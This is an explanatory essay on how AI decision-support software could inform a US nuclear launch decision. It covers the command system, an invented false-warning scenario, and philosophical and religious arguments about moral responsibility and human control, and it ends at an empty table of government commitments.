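# Moral responsibility and value judgements when AI informs a decision to use nuclear weapons

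## How AI can inform a nuclear launch decision, and what moral responsibility means

Artificial intelligence (AI) can influence a decision to use nuclear weapons even when a human gives the order. Software can interpret signals that suggest an attack, predict an adversary's next move or rank a leader's options. Philosophers, lawyers and military officers disagree about who is morally responsible when such a decision goes wrong, whether a numerical model can represent the values at stake, and why a person should make the choice at all.

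Software of this kind works inside or alongside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, inform leaders and transmit their orders to nuclear forces. The American system is the best documented. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command aircraft and ordinary phone lines, which accumulated over decades without a single overall design. The system must meet what the military calls the "always/never" requirement. Forces must always be able to carry out a president's order to launch, and a weapon must never launch or explode by accident or without that order.

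### Who may order a launch

In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, a power called sole authority. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president may take advice but needs nobody's agreement, and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) recounts that the National Security Council first wrote the rule down in 1948 and that the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. One purpose of the policy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, was to stop a rogue commander or a mistake in a missile silo from starting a war.

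Service members must obey legal orders and refuse illegal ones, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

AI could inform a president's decision to use nuclear weapons in two situations that involve very different pressure. In the first, sensors indicate, perhaps falsely, that an attack is incoming, and the military wakes the president, who has only minutes to decide. In the second, the president raises the possibility of using nuclear weapons first, perhaps during a regional war that has gone badly. No attack is incoming, so officers have time to ask why the president wants a strike.

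### Three kinds of software

A decision-support system is software that gives assessments, predictions or recommendations to the person making the decision. Three kinds are relevant to a nuclear launch decision, and they fail in different ways.

Rules-based programs follow instructions that engineers wrote in advance, such as flagging a launch if a heat source reaches a set brightness and climbs at a set rate. The same input always gives the same output, so an investigator can trace an error to a particular rule. Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile-warning systems already rely on such programs, and that planners have historically preferred them because people can predict and verify what they do. Expert systems are rules-based programs that apply rules to a store of specialist knowledge to imitate a human expert's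 judgement.

Neural-network classifiers learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules of that sort. Engineers adjust the network's internal numbers until it sorts many such examples correctly. It then gives new data a label, such as "missile" or "not a missile", usually with a score. The method handles complicated patterns well, but Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that people find it hard to reconstruct why a network reached its answer. She also notes that there is little data from nuclear crises. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so engineers training a classifier to recognise one have to rely on test launches and simulations. A score of 97 per cent from that classifier is a reliable guide to the chance of a real attack only if real conditions resemble the training examples.

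Language models are also neural networks. They learn to predict the next word from vast amounts of text, and further training makes them answer questions and follow instructions. As advisers, they could summarise intelligence, suggest what an adversary intends or argue for a course of action. In September 2025, Shanahan, a US lieutenant general, judged them too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). Models have improved since then, but a more capable model is not necessarily less opaque.

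### From the sensor to the launch

Planning for a nuclear strike begins long before a crisis. Each president keeps or replaces a classified document that sets out what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. Officials in the Pentagon and planners at Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces, turn this guidance into lists of targets and match weapons to them. Lawyers check the results. The resulting set of prepared strikes, called the "black book", stays close to the president at all times. Knight-Boyle writes that a former military aide likened it to a "Denny's breakfast menu". Planning software could help select targets or estimate damage at this stage, and people would have months to check its output.

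In a crisis, the first signal comes from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a large rocket's plume almost at once. They send the data through ground stations to the joint US-Canadian warning command NORAD, STRATCOM and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Classifiers could help to sort these signals. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude. She adds that AI could compare a new infrared signature with those of past launches, or search sensor readings for signs of a faulty instrument. All of these uses would make a false alarm less likely.

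Warning teams then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. They compare two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and ground radars, because the same fault should not affect both. The main radars have a range of about 3,000 miles and might detect an intercontinental missile only about ten minutes after launch.

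Data fusion software merges the output of many sensors into one picture. NORAD has one such tool, Pathfinder, which Mishra and Reiner say can combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Other programs could estimate the probability of an attack from troop movements and past behaviour, or search diplomatic messages for signs of escalation.

If the warning looks credible, officers open an emergency conference over secure links and bring in increasingly senior people until they reach the president. In an apparent mass attack, they would probably call the president immediately. Military and civilian advisers describe the threat, and the STRATCOM commander would probably explain the options. A language model could draft the briefing or answer questions about the adversary's motives. Shanahan warns that analysts outside the nuclear system may also use AI to write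 assessments that later feed into nuclear planning without being labelled as AI-written. The president might then rely on a machine's interpretation without knowing it.

When the president wants to discuss strikes, the officer in charge at the Pentagon centre starts a formal decision conference. The president can choose from the black book, ask for something new, or wait and see whether any warheads land. STRATCOM's planners can design a small new strike fairly quickly, but a crisis would leave no time to design one with hundreds of weapons. AI could shorten that work, forecast the consequences of each option or rank the options by preference.

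To give the order, the president reads out an identifying code from a card known as the "biscuit". The command centre converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which Knight-Boyle estimates it could send within one minute. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50. Two crews are enough to launch, so the missiles would still go if the other six officers refused. They could leave their silos two minutes after the order reaches the crews; submarines need about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall a missile in flight. Air Force and Space Force officers in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* hope that AI will help orders arrive quickly and securely, but insist that a machine alone will never decide to use the weapons.

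Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that. Detection, assessment, the conference and the launch would use up much of this time. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

That figure applies to a decision to fire before the attack lands, which the president does not have to make. American submarines might well survive a first strike, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, so the United States could retaliate later. But critics of prompt launch argue that the silo-based missiles would not survive, and that fear of losing them pushes a president towards firing on a warning alone. Defenders doubt that any president would read ambiguous signals as an all-out attack. Their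 argument is somewhat weaker if software makes ambiguous signals look clear.

### What is in use in late 2026

Public statements about AI in nuclear command seem to contradict one another. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But six months earlier, the head of STRATCOM had told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and promised to keep a human in the loop (quoted in Hays, 2026, *On the Precipice*). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI.

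Much of the conflict comes from the word "AI". Rules-based software has long been part of missile warning. Agahi calls the existing systems semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track possible launches and human operators interpret the results. Newer methods are appearing alongside these systems. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced plans in September 2026 for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

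The Pentagon seems to be adopting AI faster in other areas than in nuclear command. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts of military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" to ordinary planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the department was still making progress on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command. That September, Isabelle Williams argued more urgently in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, and that governments have only a limited understanding of the risks. Both accounts can be true, because software that the military adopts for conventional war can affect nuclear decisions through shared sensors, analysts and networks, even if nobody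 makes nuclear AI a priority.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can establish. The president's guidance is classified, and Congress receives only an unclassified description of it. Outsiders cannot inspect the strike options or test the warning software. The government itself may lack a complete picture, since the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and far more conventional systems feed into them. The public record indicates that missile warning already uses rules-based programs and data fusion and is moving toward machine learning, while the surrounding bureaucracy increasingly uses language models. It contains no confirmed case of a language model ranking nuclear options for a leader.

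### An invented case: the convincing false warning

Suppose the United States is three weeks into a regional war with a nuclear-armed adversary. NORAD has a fusion system with a neural-network classifier. STRATCOM has a language-model planning aid that reads the fused warning, the president's guidance and the black book, then ranks the options and gives reasons. A human is in the loop, meaning that no weapon fires unless a person takes a positive step to authorise it.

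| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The adversary fires a large salvo of conventional missiles at a target in its own region. Satellites detect the heat. |
| 3 | The fusion system reports a possible attack on the American missile fields. |
| 5 | The president joins the emergency conference. |
| 10 | The system raises its confidence to 97 per cent. The display shows satellites and radar in agreement, and the duty officers endorse the warning. |
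| 11 | The planning aid ranks a strike on the adversary's missile bases first and waiting second. Its main reason is that delay could cost the United States its land-based missiles. |
| 14 | The president, after hearing the STRATCOM commander, orders the strike. |
| 17 | The first missiles leave their silos. |
| 30 | No warhead has reached the United States. |

The strike kills several hundred thousand people, most of them civilians. Investigators later find that everyone in the chain followed procedure, but the classifier had misjudged the course of the conventional missiles. The radar data had a gap, and the fusion system had filled it with a track calculated from the satellite data. That track repeated the same error but looked like independent confirmation. An engineer had described the gap-filling feature in a test report two years earlier, but none of the officers on duty had seen the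 report.

Early-warning systems have raised false alarms before. The fusion system is close to existing tools, but the planning aid does more than any publicly documented system.

### What moral responsibility means

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can praise or blame for what it does. An ordinary adult is a moral agent, unlike a radar. Philosophers dispute whether an organisation such as an army or a company can be one, and some ask whether future machines could be. Most consider current software a product of moral agents rather than an agent itself.

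Blameworthiness means deserving blame for an act. Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually required two conditions for it, control and knowledge. The control condition requires that the person could have acted otherwise and was not compelled by force or an overwhelming threat. The knowledge condition requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing, so ignorance is not automatically an excuse. A duty officer who received the engineer's report and left it unread may be more blameworthy than one who never saw it, even if both believed the same thing at minute 10. Both conditions come in degrees. A president with four minutes and a display showing high confidence has less control, and less chance to learn the truth, than one with four days.

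Lack of control or knowledge is an excuse, which reduces the blame for an act but leaves the act wrong. A justification is a stronger defence because it denies that the act was wrong. Someone who says that the president "did nothing wrong" in the invented case might mean that the president had an excuse or that the act was justified, and these two claims need different arguments.

People also use the word "responsible" in senses that carry no blame. Causal responsibility means only that something helped bring about an outcome. The gap in the radar data was causally responsible for the strike, and so were the engineers, the officers and the president. Role responsibility means having the duties that come with a post. Cortino and Murphy note, for example, that the STRATCOM commander has been responsible for the health of the entire NC3 enterprise since 2018. Because of that duty, the commander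 is answerable for a failure even if no reasonable commander could have prevented it.

Legal responsibility depends on what the law forbids and whom a court may punish or hold liable. It can differ from moral responsibility, since a person may deserve blame for giving a lawful order or very little blame for breaching regulations. Formal position matters a great deal in law. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's chief military adviser, is in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Morally, an adviser whose advice proves decisive can deserve blame whether or not they had the power to give the order.

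The strike itself can be judged using just war theory, the tradition of moral thought about when states may fight and by what means. Its principle of discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, requires those who fight to aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. Its principle of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. In the invented case, the president aimed at missile bases and expected to prevent further launches against American cities. The strike foreseeably killed civilians, and the attack that seemed to justify their deaths was not happening.

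## The view that only a person may decide to kill on this scale

Some people who accept software elsewhere in nuclear command still hold that a machine must never decide to launch. One reason is that current systems make mistakes, but this would matter less as they improved. Four other arguments would apply even to a machine that never misread a sensor. Philosophers developed most of them for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, call such objections deontological, meaning they would count against a weapon even if it achieved a legitimate military aim with the fewest possible casualties.

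Suppose the planning aid in the invented case decides rather than advises. At minute 14 it sends the launch order itself, and the president learns of it afterwards. The targets and the deaths stay the same. Anyone who thinks this version is morally worse has to explain why it matters that the president makes the decision.

### The Holy See

The Catholic Church is a prominent defender of this view. In June 2024, Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who represents the Holy See, the Church's central government, at the United Nations in Geneva, repeated the sentence to government experts there that August and asked for a legally binding agreement (Watkins, 2024). According to The Catholic Herald (2025), he also distinguishes a "choice" among options, which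 a program can make, from a "decision", which is a human act that involves weighing considerations such as human dignity. In his terms, the planning aid's ranking is a choice, and only the president can decide.

Two Vatican departments restated the position in January 2025 in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence. Francis had approved the note two weeks earlier, Fortune (2025) reported. It calls lethal autonomous weapons a "cause for grave ethical concern" because they lack the human capacity for moral judgement. The passage, reproduced in Aleteia's *AI weapons should never be used in war, says Vatican* (2026), concerns systems that can identify and strike targets without direct human intervention, and does not cover software that only advises.

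Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, used broader terms. Aleteia reports that by March 2026 he had asked countries not to use AI in war. His first encyclical, an authoritative letter called *Magnifica Humanitas*, appeared on 25 May 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes it as saying that nobody may delegate the use of lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", and that such force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". A nuclear launch, which is both lethal and irreversible, also falls under a passage cited by the American bishops' conference (USCCB), in which Leo forbids people to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems.

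Leo also called just war theory "outdated", though he still accepted a right to self-defence in the strictest sense, according to USCCB's *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love in the digital world* (2026). Even a machine that followed the theory's rules perfectly would therefore probably not satisfy him.

Some Catholics want governments to turn the encyclical into law. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit and humanitarian worker, takes Leo's call to "disarm" AI literally and asks states for a treaty banning autonomous weapons designed to target people. He insists on meaningful human control, meaning that a person understands the situation, can choose otherwise and can answer for the outcome.

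In the passage on irreversible decisions, Leo writes that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person. Philosophers have turned similar ideas into arguments whose premises a reader without religious faith can accept or reject one by one.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons. One is that no set of rules can capture moral judgement. The other would hold even if a machine's moral decisions were as good as a person's:

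1. A killing in war is justified only if whoever decides on it acts for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons of its own.
3. So a killing that a machine decides on is not justified, even if a person could have justified the same killing.

The demand for right reasons is old. Augustine and Aquinas both cared about a soldier's motives as well as his conduct. Purves and colleagues defend this demand with imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who wants to kill members of a group he hates but shoots only lawful targets. Another is a sociopath to whom the deaths mean nothing. Many people would object to sending such men to war even if neither ever broke a rule, and an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath.

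The claim that machines have no reasons depends on a theory of what reasons are. On the accounts these philosophers find most plausible, acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and a system probably has to be conscious to have them. The planning aid in the invented case prints reasons beside its ranking, but on this theory the printed text does not show that the software acted for those reasons. A reader who thinks that a system can have reasons without being conscious will reject this step of the argument.

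Purves and colleagues argue that it always counts against an autonomous weapon that it does not act for the right reasons. They do not treat this as grounds for an absolute ban, because they think a weapon that behaved much better than human soldiers might still be permissible.

One difficulty for the argument is that a machine that cannot kill for good reasons cannot kill for bad ones either. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped to devise the argument, concede that if most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. The roboticist Ronald Arkin uses the average soldier's conduct as the standard for machines. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* considers this standard low, given the war crimes that American troops admitted to in an army study from Iraq. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to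 Kill?* raises the possibility that machines would be preferable even to soldiers with ideal motives as a means of preserving human life.

The same difficulty is acute in a nuclear launch, because the short encrypted order that reaches a missile crew gives no reasons for the strike. Missile and bomber crews may obey out of duty, habit or fear of punishment. If everyone involved had to act for the right reasons, nuclear forces under full human control would often fail to meet the requirement too. The requirement is more plausible if it applies only to the person who decides whether to strike. But a president may also act for poor reasons, such as a wish to look strong, and by that standard the launch would be as unjustified as one ordered by a machine.

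In the original version of the invented case, the president wanted to prevent further launches against American cities. That is the right kind of reason, but several hundred thousand people died because the belief behind it was false. The argument can explain why the version without a president is worse, but a president's good motives do little to protect people when the president is convinced of something false.

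### What the victims are owed

A second argument concerns the dignity of the people killed. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, and Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, each developed a version of it in the early 2010s. They held that before someone is killed, a human being must consider whether that death is warranted, because doing so requires understanding what death is and what it takes away. A machine has no such understanding, so letting it decide means treating the victims as objects to sort, which violates their dignity.

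A wrong can consist of more than physical harm. If soldiers shoot a prisoner without a trial, they wrong him even if a court would certainly have passed the same sentence. Defenders of the dignity argument think that a machine's decision to kill denies its victims something comparable. This is how they can answer the obvious objection that, in both versions of the invented case, the same people burn in the same fires and most of them never learn how the order came about.

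Robert Sparrow, whose work on "killer robots" shaped much of this debate, thinks that a just attack requires a relationship between persons, in which the attacker acknowledges what makes the target legitimate. In his view, sending a robot instead treats the enemy "like vermin". Skerker and colleagues object that if the robot is a mere tool, the relationship still holds between the target and the person who sent it, and if the robot is a full moral agent, it can make the acknowledgement itself.

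Their own proposal relies on an implicit contract in which soldiers give up their right not to be attacked in return for permission to attack enemy soldiers. They give up this right only to beings that can have duties and understand the value of a life. A commander who lets a machine choose the targets passes on a permission that is not transferable, like an accountant who sends a client's private papers to another firm. Civilians accept only the narrower risk of unintended deaths that the principle of proportionality allows.

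Paul Scharre doubts that anybody in war has ever had a right to a dignified death. According to *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, an article in The Strategy Bridge, he calls the complaint that autonomous weapons deny people such a death "unusual, almost bizarre", because no legal, ethical or historical tradition obliges soldiers to give their enemies one. The article also points out that machines do not feel anger or a desire for revenge, so they might make war less cruel.

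The size of a nuclear strike makes the demand for consideration even harder to meet. In the invented case, the president has four minutes between the 97 per cent reading and the order. If 300,000 people die and the president spends all four minutes thinking about them, each gets less than a thousandth of a second, which is too short for anyone to consider them one by one. A defender of the view could ask for less, perhaps that the president understand in general what it means to destroy so many lives. A machine would still fail that test, but so might a president who thinks only in terms of target lists.

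The dignity argument has a deeper problem when the target is a city. Sparrow takes his idea of respect from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1972 that an attack should target an enemy's military capacity and not the ordinary lives of its people. Skerker and colleagues read this as a condition on the choice of target. Soldiers respect an enemy by attacking him for something he chose to do, such as taking up arms, but the residents of a city have made no such choice. On this reading, a president who aims at a city shows its people no more respect than a program would. The argument then gives a reason not to attack the city at all, and hardly any reason to prefer that a person order the attack.

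It is more useful when the targets are military. The strike in the invented case targeted missile bases, and somebody still had to judge whether the expected civilian deaths were excessive. The president could have asked how many people lived nearby. The planning aid's main argument for striking was the possible loss of American missiles.

### A decision that weighs on someone

In March 1981, Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor known for his work on negotiation, proposed moving the nuclear launch codes from the briefcase of the naval officer who followed the president to a capsule next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would carry a large butcher's knife, and to launch, the president would first have to kill the volunteer by hand. Fisher imagined the president saying, "George, I'm sorry but tens of millions must die." *The Heart of Deterrence* (Wellerstein 2012) quotes the plan at length.

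He worried that the language of a staff meeting could let a president approve "SIOP Plan One", a reference to the war plan of the time, without picturing the dead. He thought that seeing blood on the White House carpet would make the deaths real to the president.

The argument behind the proposal is that no one should order killing on this scale unless the reality of the deaths weighs on them, because someone who feels nothing has not fully understood the choice and may make it too easily. On this view, a machine should not give the order because it feels nothing.

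Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were horrified. They told him that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement and that the president "might never push the button". Wellerstein considers this reply central, since deterrence depends on both cold calculation and terror. The friends had a point, because killing an innocent person at close range tests a president's squeamishness as well as their moral understanding. A president who could not do it might also fail to carry out a threat that was deterring an attack, and one who could do it calmly might be more dangerous than most. Vivid feelings can also mislead, because people can care more about one man whose name they know than about a million strangers.

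In the mid-1980s, the physicist Owen Chamberlain suggested a way to give leaders a personal stake without making them kill. The 200 most important political and military figures in each superpower would each send a family member to live in the other. He admitted that this was a gimmick. Wellerstein explains its appeal through moral hazard, the tendency to take greater risks when other people bear the consequences. A machine is an extreme case because it has no family or life to lose.

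In a 1973 essay on "dirty hands", the political philosopher Michael Walzer imagined a leader who orders the torture of a prisoner to find bombs hidden in a city. He thought the leader might be right to do it but would still be guilty of a serious wrong. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* applies this idea to military AI under the name "moral remainder", the guilt that is left even when violence prevents something worse. A good leader feels this guilt afterwards, and the prospect of it may discourage the next leader from ordering such violence lightly. A program can count civilian deaths against an option, but it does not feel guilty about them after it finds the option with the best total.

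If the warning in the invented case had been true and the strike had saved American cities, the president would still, in Walzer's view, bear guilt for the civilians who died near the missile bases. But the warning was false and the strike prevented nothing, so the president can claim at most an excuse. Walzer's account therefore fits a justified launch better than a mistaken one. The president may feel terrible remorse after the mistake, but it is a different kind from the remorse that would follow a justified launch.

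Guilt also comes too late for the victims, and some leaders may never feel it. The argument is strongest if the expectation of guilt restrains people beforehand, which is a factual claim about how they behave under extreme pressure. Filler warns against protecting one's conscience in ways that harm others. A commander who rejects an AI system that could reasonably have reduced civilian deaths has dirty hands too. If a classifier prevented false alarms, for example, it would be hard to justify removing it so that a president could feel fully responsible for a decision.

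### Refusal and mercy

Even when the case for a strike seems complete, a person can refuse to launch because they think the order is wrong or want to spare people whom the rules would allow them to kill. The final argument starts from the premise that a decision to kill on this scale should allow for such a refusal. Only a moral agent can set aside instructions for a moral reason, so on this argument no machine should make the final decision. Filler makes a similar point when he writes that machines do not seek revenge but cannot recognise mercy.

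Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, explains why engineers would struggle to build a weapon with this ability. He distinguishes a machine that merely acts without supervision from an autonomous one, which can reflect on its goals and reject them. The first kind still works within the limits its makers set, however complicated its learning. An autonomous machine could disagree with its commanders, so no army could rely on it. Armed forces would therefore want machines that cannot refuse in the relevant sense.

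Engineers can still build restraint into a machine. In the invented case, a rule forbidding a launch until a warhead has landed would have stopped the strike, because nothing had arrived by minute 30. The rule would have worked however frightened people were, and it would have spared those near the missile bases just as a person's mercy would have. A defender of the argument can answer that a rule covers only the situations its designers imagined, while a person can hesitate in one that nobody foresaw. The strength of that answer depends on how often people hesitate and how often they are right to do so.

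A person who can feel mercy can also feel vengeful, whereas a machine would act from neither feeling. After a real attack, retaliation might save nobody, and a president could decide to spare the other country's population. But the same president, having just lost several cities, might instead want to kill as many people there as possible.

Most missile officers have little power to refuse, since a launch can go ahead without them. The argument therefore mainly supports protecting the president's freedom to refuse, and perhaps that of a few senior officers. It also does not cover some well-known examples of restraint. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false missile warning in 1983, doubted his equipment, and good software might also have flagged the warning as unreliable.

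### When the machine only advises

In the original version of the invented case, the president gave the order, so none of the four arguments is a complete objection to it, though some still apply to the advice.

The right-reasons argument hardly applies to a president who listens to a recommendation and then acts on their own reasons. It becomes relevant if the president's only reason is that the system ranked a strike first. A president who trusts a classifier about whether missiles are coming is accepting a factual claim, as people often do from experts. The ranking, however, includes a judgement about whether the possible loss of American missiles justifies killing people in another country. A president who accepts it without thinking about that trade-off has adopted a moral conclusion but has no reasons for it.

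On the contract theory, what matters is who selects the targets. Skerker and colleagues observe that when a soldier fires a gun, the soldier does the targeting. The president in the invented case picked an option from the black book, which human planners had prepared, so people did the targeting. That would be much less clear if software had designed a new strike and the president had approved it within a minute. Asaro and Heyns might also object to a briefing that left out the victims, since the president cannot consider people the briefing does not mention.

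The argument from conscience applies most directly to advisers. Filler fears that a confident prediction will make a leader feel that technology has compelled the strike, and that the algorithm will become a "synthetic scapegoat". Leo XIV accepts that AI can help to protect civilians, but he also warns that it can "lower the threshold for the use of force" and "shield people from responsibility", according to National Catholic Reporter's *AI will make war worse, Pope Leo warns*. Leaders can make scapegoats of human advisers too, but a general can respond to the accusation.

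An adviser without feelings can still recommend restraint. In *AI In The Line Of Fire*, a fictional program called Prometheus recommends a demonstration strike with a small nuclear weapon and predicts no civilian deaths. The defence minister protests that it "doesn't feel". In a later version of the scene, Prometheus recommends a pause, and the president agrees. The program feels no more than before, but its designers have trained it differently and given it an ethical framework. Fisher's argument depends on whether the advice makes the deaths vivid or hides them. A briefing that opened with the number of people living around the missile bases would make their deaths more vivid to the president, whether a person or a program had written it.

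An AI adviser leaves the president free to refuse, but it could reduce the number of other people who might object. An officer in the emergency conference can plead with the president or resign, while an AI adviser that replaced that officer could give only a written warning.

The passage from the Holy See's *Antiqua et Nova* concerns weapons that strike without direct human intervention, so it does not cover the original version of the invented case, in which the president gave the order freely. Leo's encyclical may cover it, because he objects to "opaque" processes as well as automated ones and requires human control to be "self-aware". The president did not know that the radar track on the display was a copy of the satellite data, and had no practical way to find out before minute 14.

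## The view that AI may advise if an accountable person decides

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep nuclear weapons, or the decision to use them, under human control. None of their promises rules out AI advice. Many analysts accept that software may inform a nuclear decision, as long as a person makes it and answers for it. On this view, it was acceptable in principle to give the president in the invented case a classifier and a planning aid, because the president could still refuse to strike.

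In his 2025 Senate testimony, General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, promised a human in the loop and said that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, quotes him while arguing for more AI in war planning. Authority is the power to give the order, and accountability means having to answer for it. A leader who kept that power but could blame the software for the result would meet Cotton's condition on authority but not on accountability.

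By March 2026, Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, was telling a House committee that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Correll mentioned the analysis of "vast data streams", which is very different from ranking strikes, but the results can still appear in a president's briefing.

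### What a leader could gain

A president without AI must rely on imperfect sensors, a few officers on a secure line and a printed list of strike options. Defenders of AI advice hope it would improve warnings, leave more time to decide, offer more options and calm a leader close to panic.

Some Chinese experts also hope that AI will improve early warning. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2018 report in which researchers at Tsinghua University argued that more credible information would benefit countries that distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions. In 2022, a scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued that more reliable early warning would make misjudgement less likely. Other Chinese experts worry that AI will weaken deterrence and intensify escalation.

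A false alarm in November 1979 suggests that better analysis has limits. Somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then reported an attack. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains the same data that a real attack would produce. Somebody had to look beyond the sensors to find the mistake. AI can help with noisy or contradictory signals, but it is much less useful when the signals are clear and false.

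*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI could also sort data faster than people can, which might give leaders more time to respond. Leaders have the least time when the attacker is a neighbouring country. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too little time for leaders to confer, so Pakistan has good reason to want faster software. But faster analysis would help only if the sensor data showed whether a warhead was nuclear or conventional.

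The leader may not get the extra time that software saves. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, warns that AI could speed up operations so much that people can no longer oversee the important decisions. In the invented case, the system reported an attack at minute 3, but the president still had only three minutes between the planning aid's ranking and the order.

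Peters, who works on national security at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, is more interested in the choice of options. He wants planners to use AI to forecast how an adversary would react to each one. In his example, a model of Chinese decision-making considers an American attack with conventional weapons on a naval base on Hainan island. It gives these chances:

- 68 per cent that China would attack American bases in Guam and Japan with conventional weapons;
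- 20 per cent that China would do nothing;
- 10 per cent that it would destroy the base in Guam with a nuclear weapon;
- 2 per cent that it would strike Hawaii with one.

A commander who had thought of the raid as purely conventional would see a 12 per cent chance of a nuclear reply. The model could also compare nuclear options and look for the one most likely to end the fighting. Peters would treat its answer as one input and let people choose the targets and the military action. He argues that if AI predicts an adversary's reactions better than humans do, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

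It is hard to know whether that condition holds. There is hardly any record of similar attacks on nuclear-armed countries against which to check a forecast of 10 per cent. Lin considers AI risky for judging intent, and better suited to tasks whose results people can measure. Human experts lack the same record, as Peters could reply, but a general's statement that China would "probably" use conventional weapons sounds less precise than a forecast of 68 per cent.

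The international relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler focus on how AI could help a leader understand an adversary. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises their argument. AI is unemotional, and it can analyse data and help work out which of several motives might explain an adversary's actions. But it cannot feel fear or trust, which influence how people decide. Holmes and Wheeler therefore want AI to complement a leader's judgement, including empathy for the other side, rather than replace it.

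The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 shows how AI advice and human judgement might fit together. The Soviet missiles in Cuba could have been preparation for an attack, a bargaining chip or a way to protect Cuba. A program could have listed these motives and compared each with the evidence while some of President Kennedy's advisers were pressing for air strikes. But the settlement depended partly on whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, trusted Kennedy's private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, so Kennedy had to imagine how that promise would look to a frightened rival.

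A sceptic could answer that a program might predict fear accurately without feeling it, much as a doctor can recognise a pain they have never had. Leaders also vary in how well they understand their enemies. Still, empathy might have helped in the invented case. A president who asked why the adversary would invite its own destruction three weeks into a regional war would have had a reason, independent of the sensors, to doubt the 97 per cent reading.

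### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the commitments that governments had made by July 2026 on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. It includes commitments from the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and from India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea. The wording varies, and only some of the commitments cover the information that leads to a decision.

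| Date | Who | Promise | Covers the information behind a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
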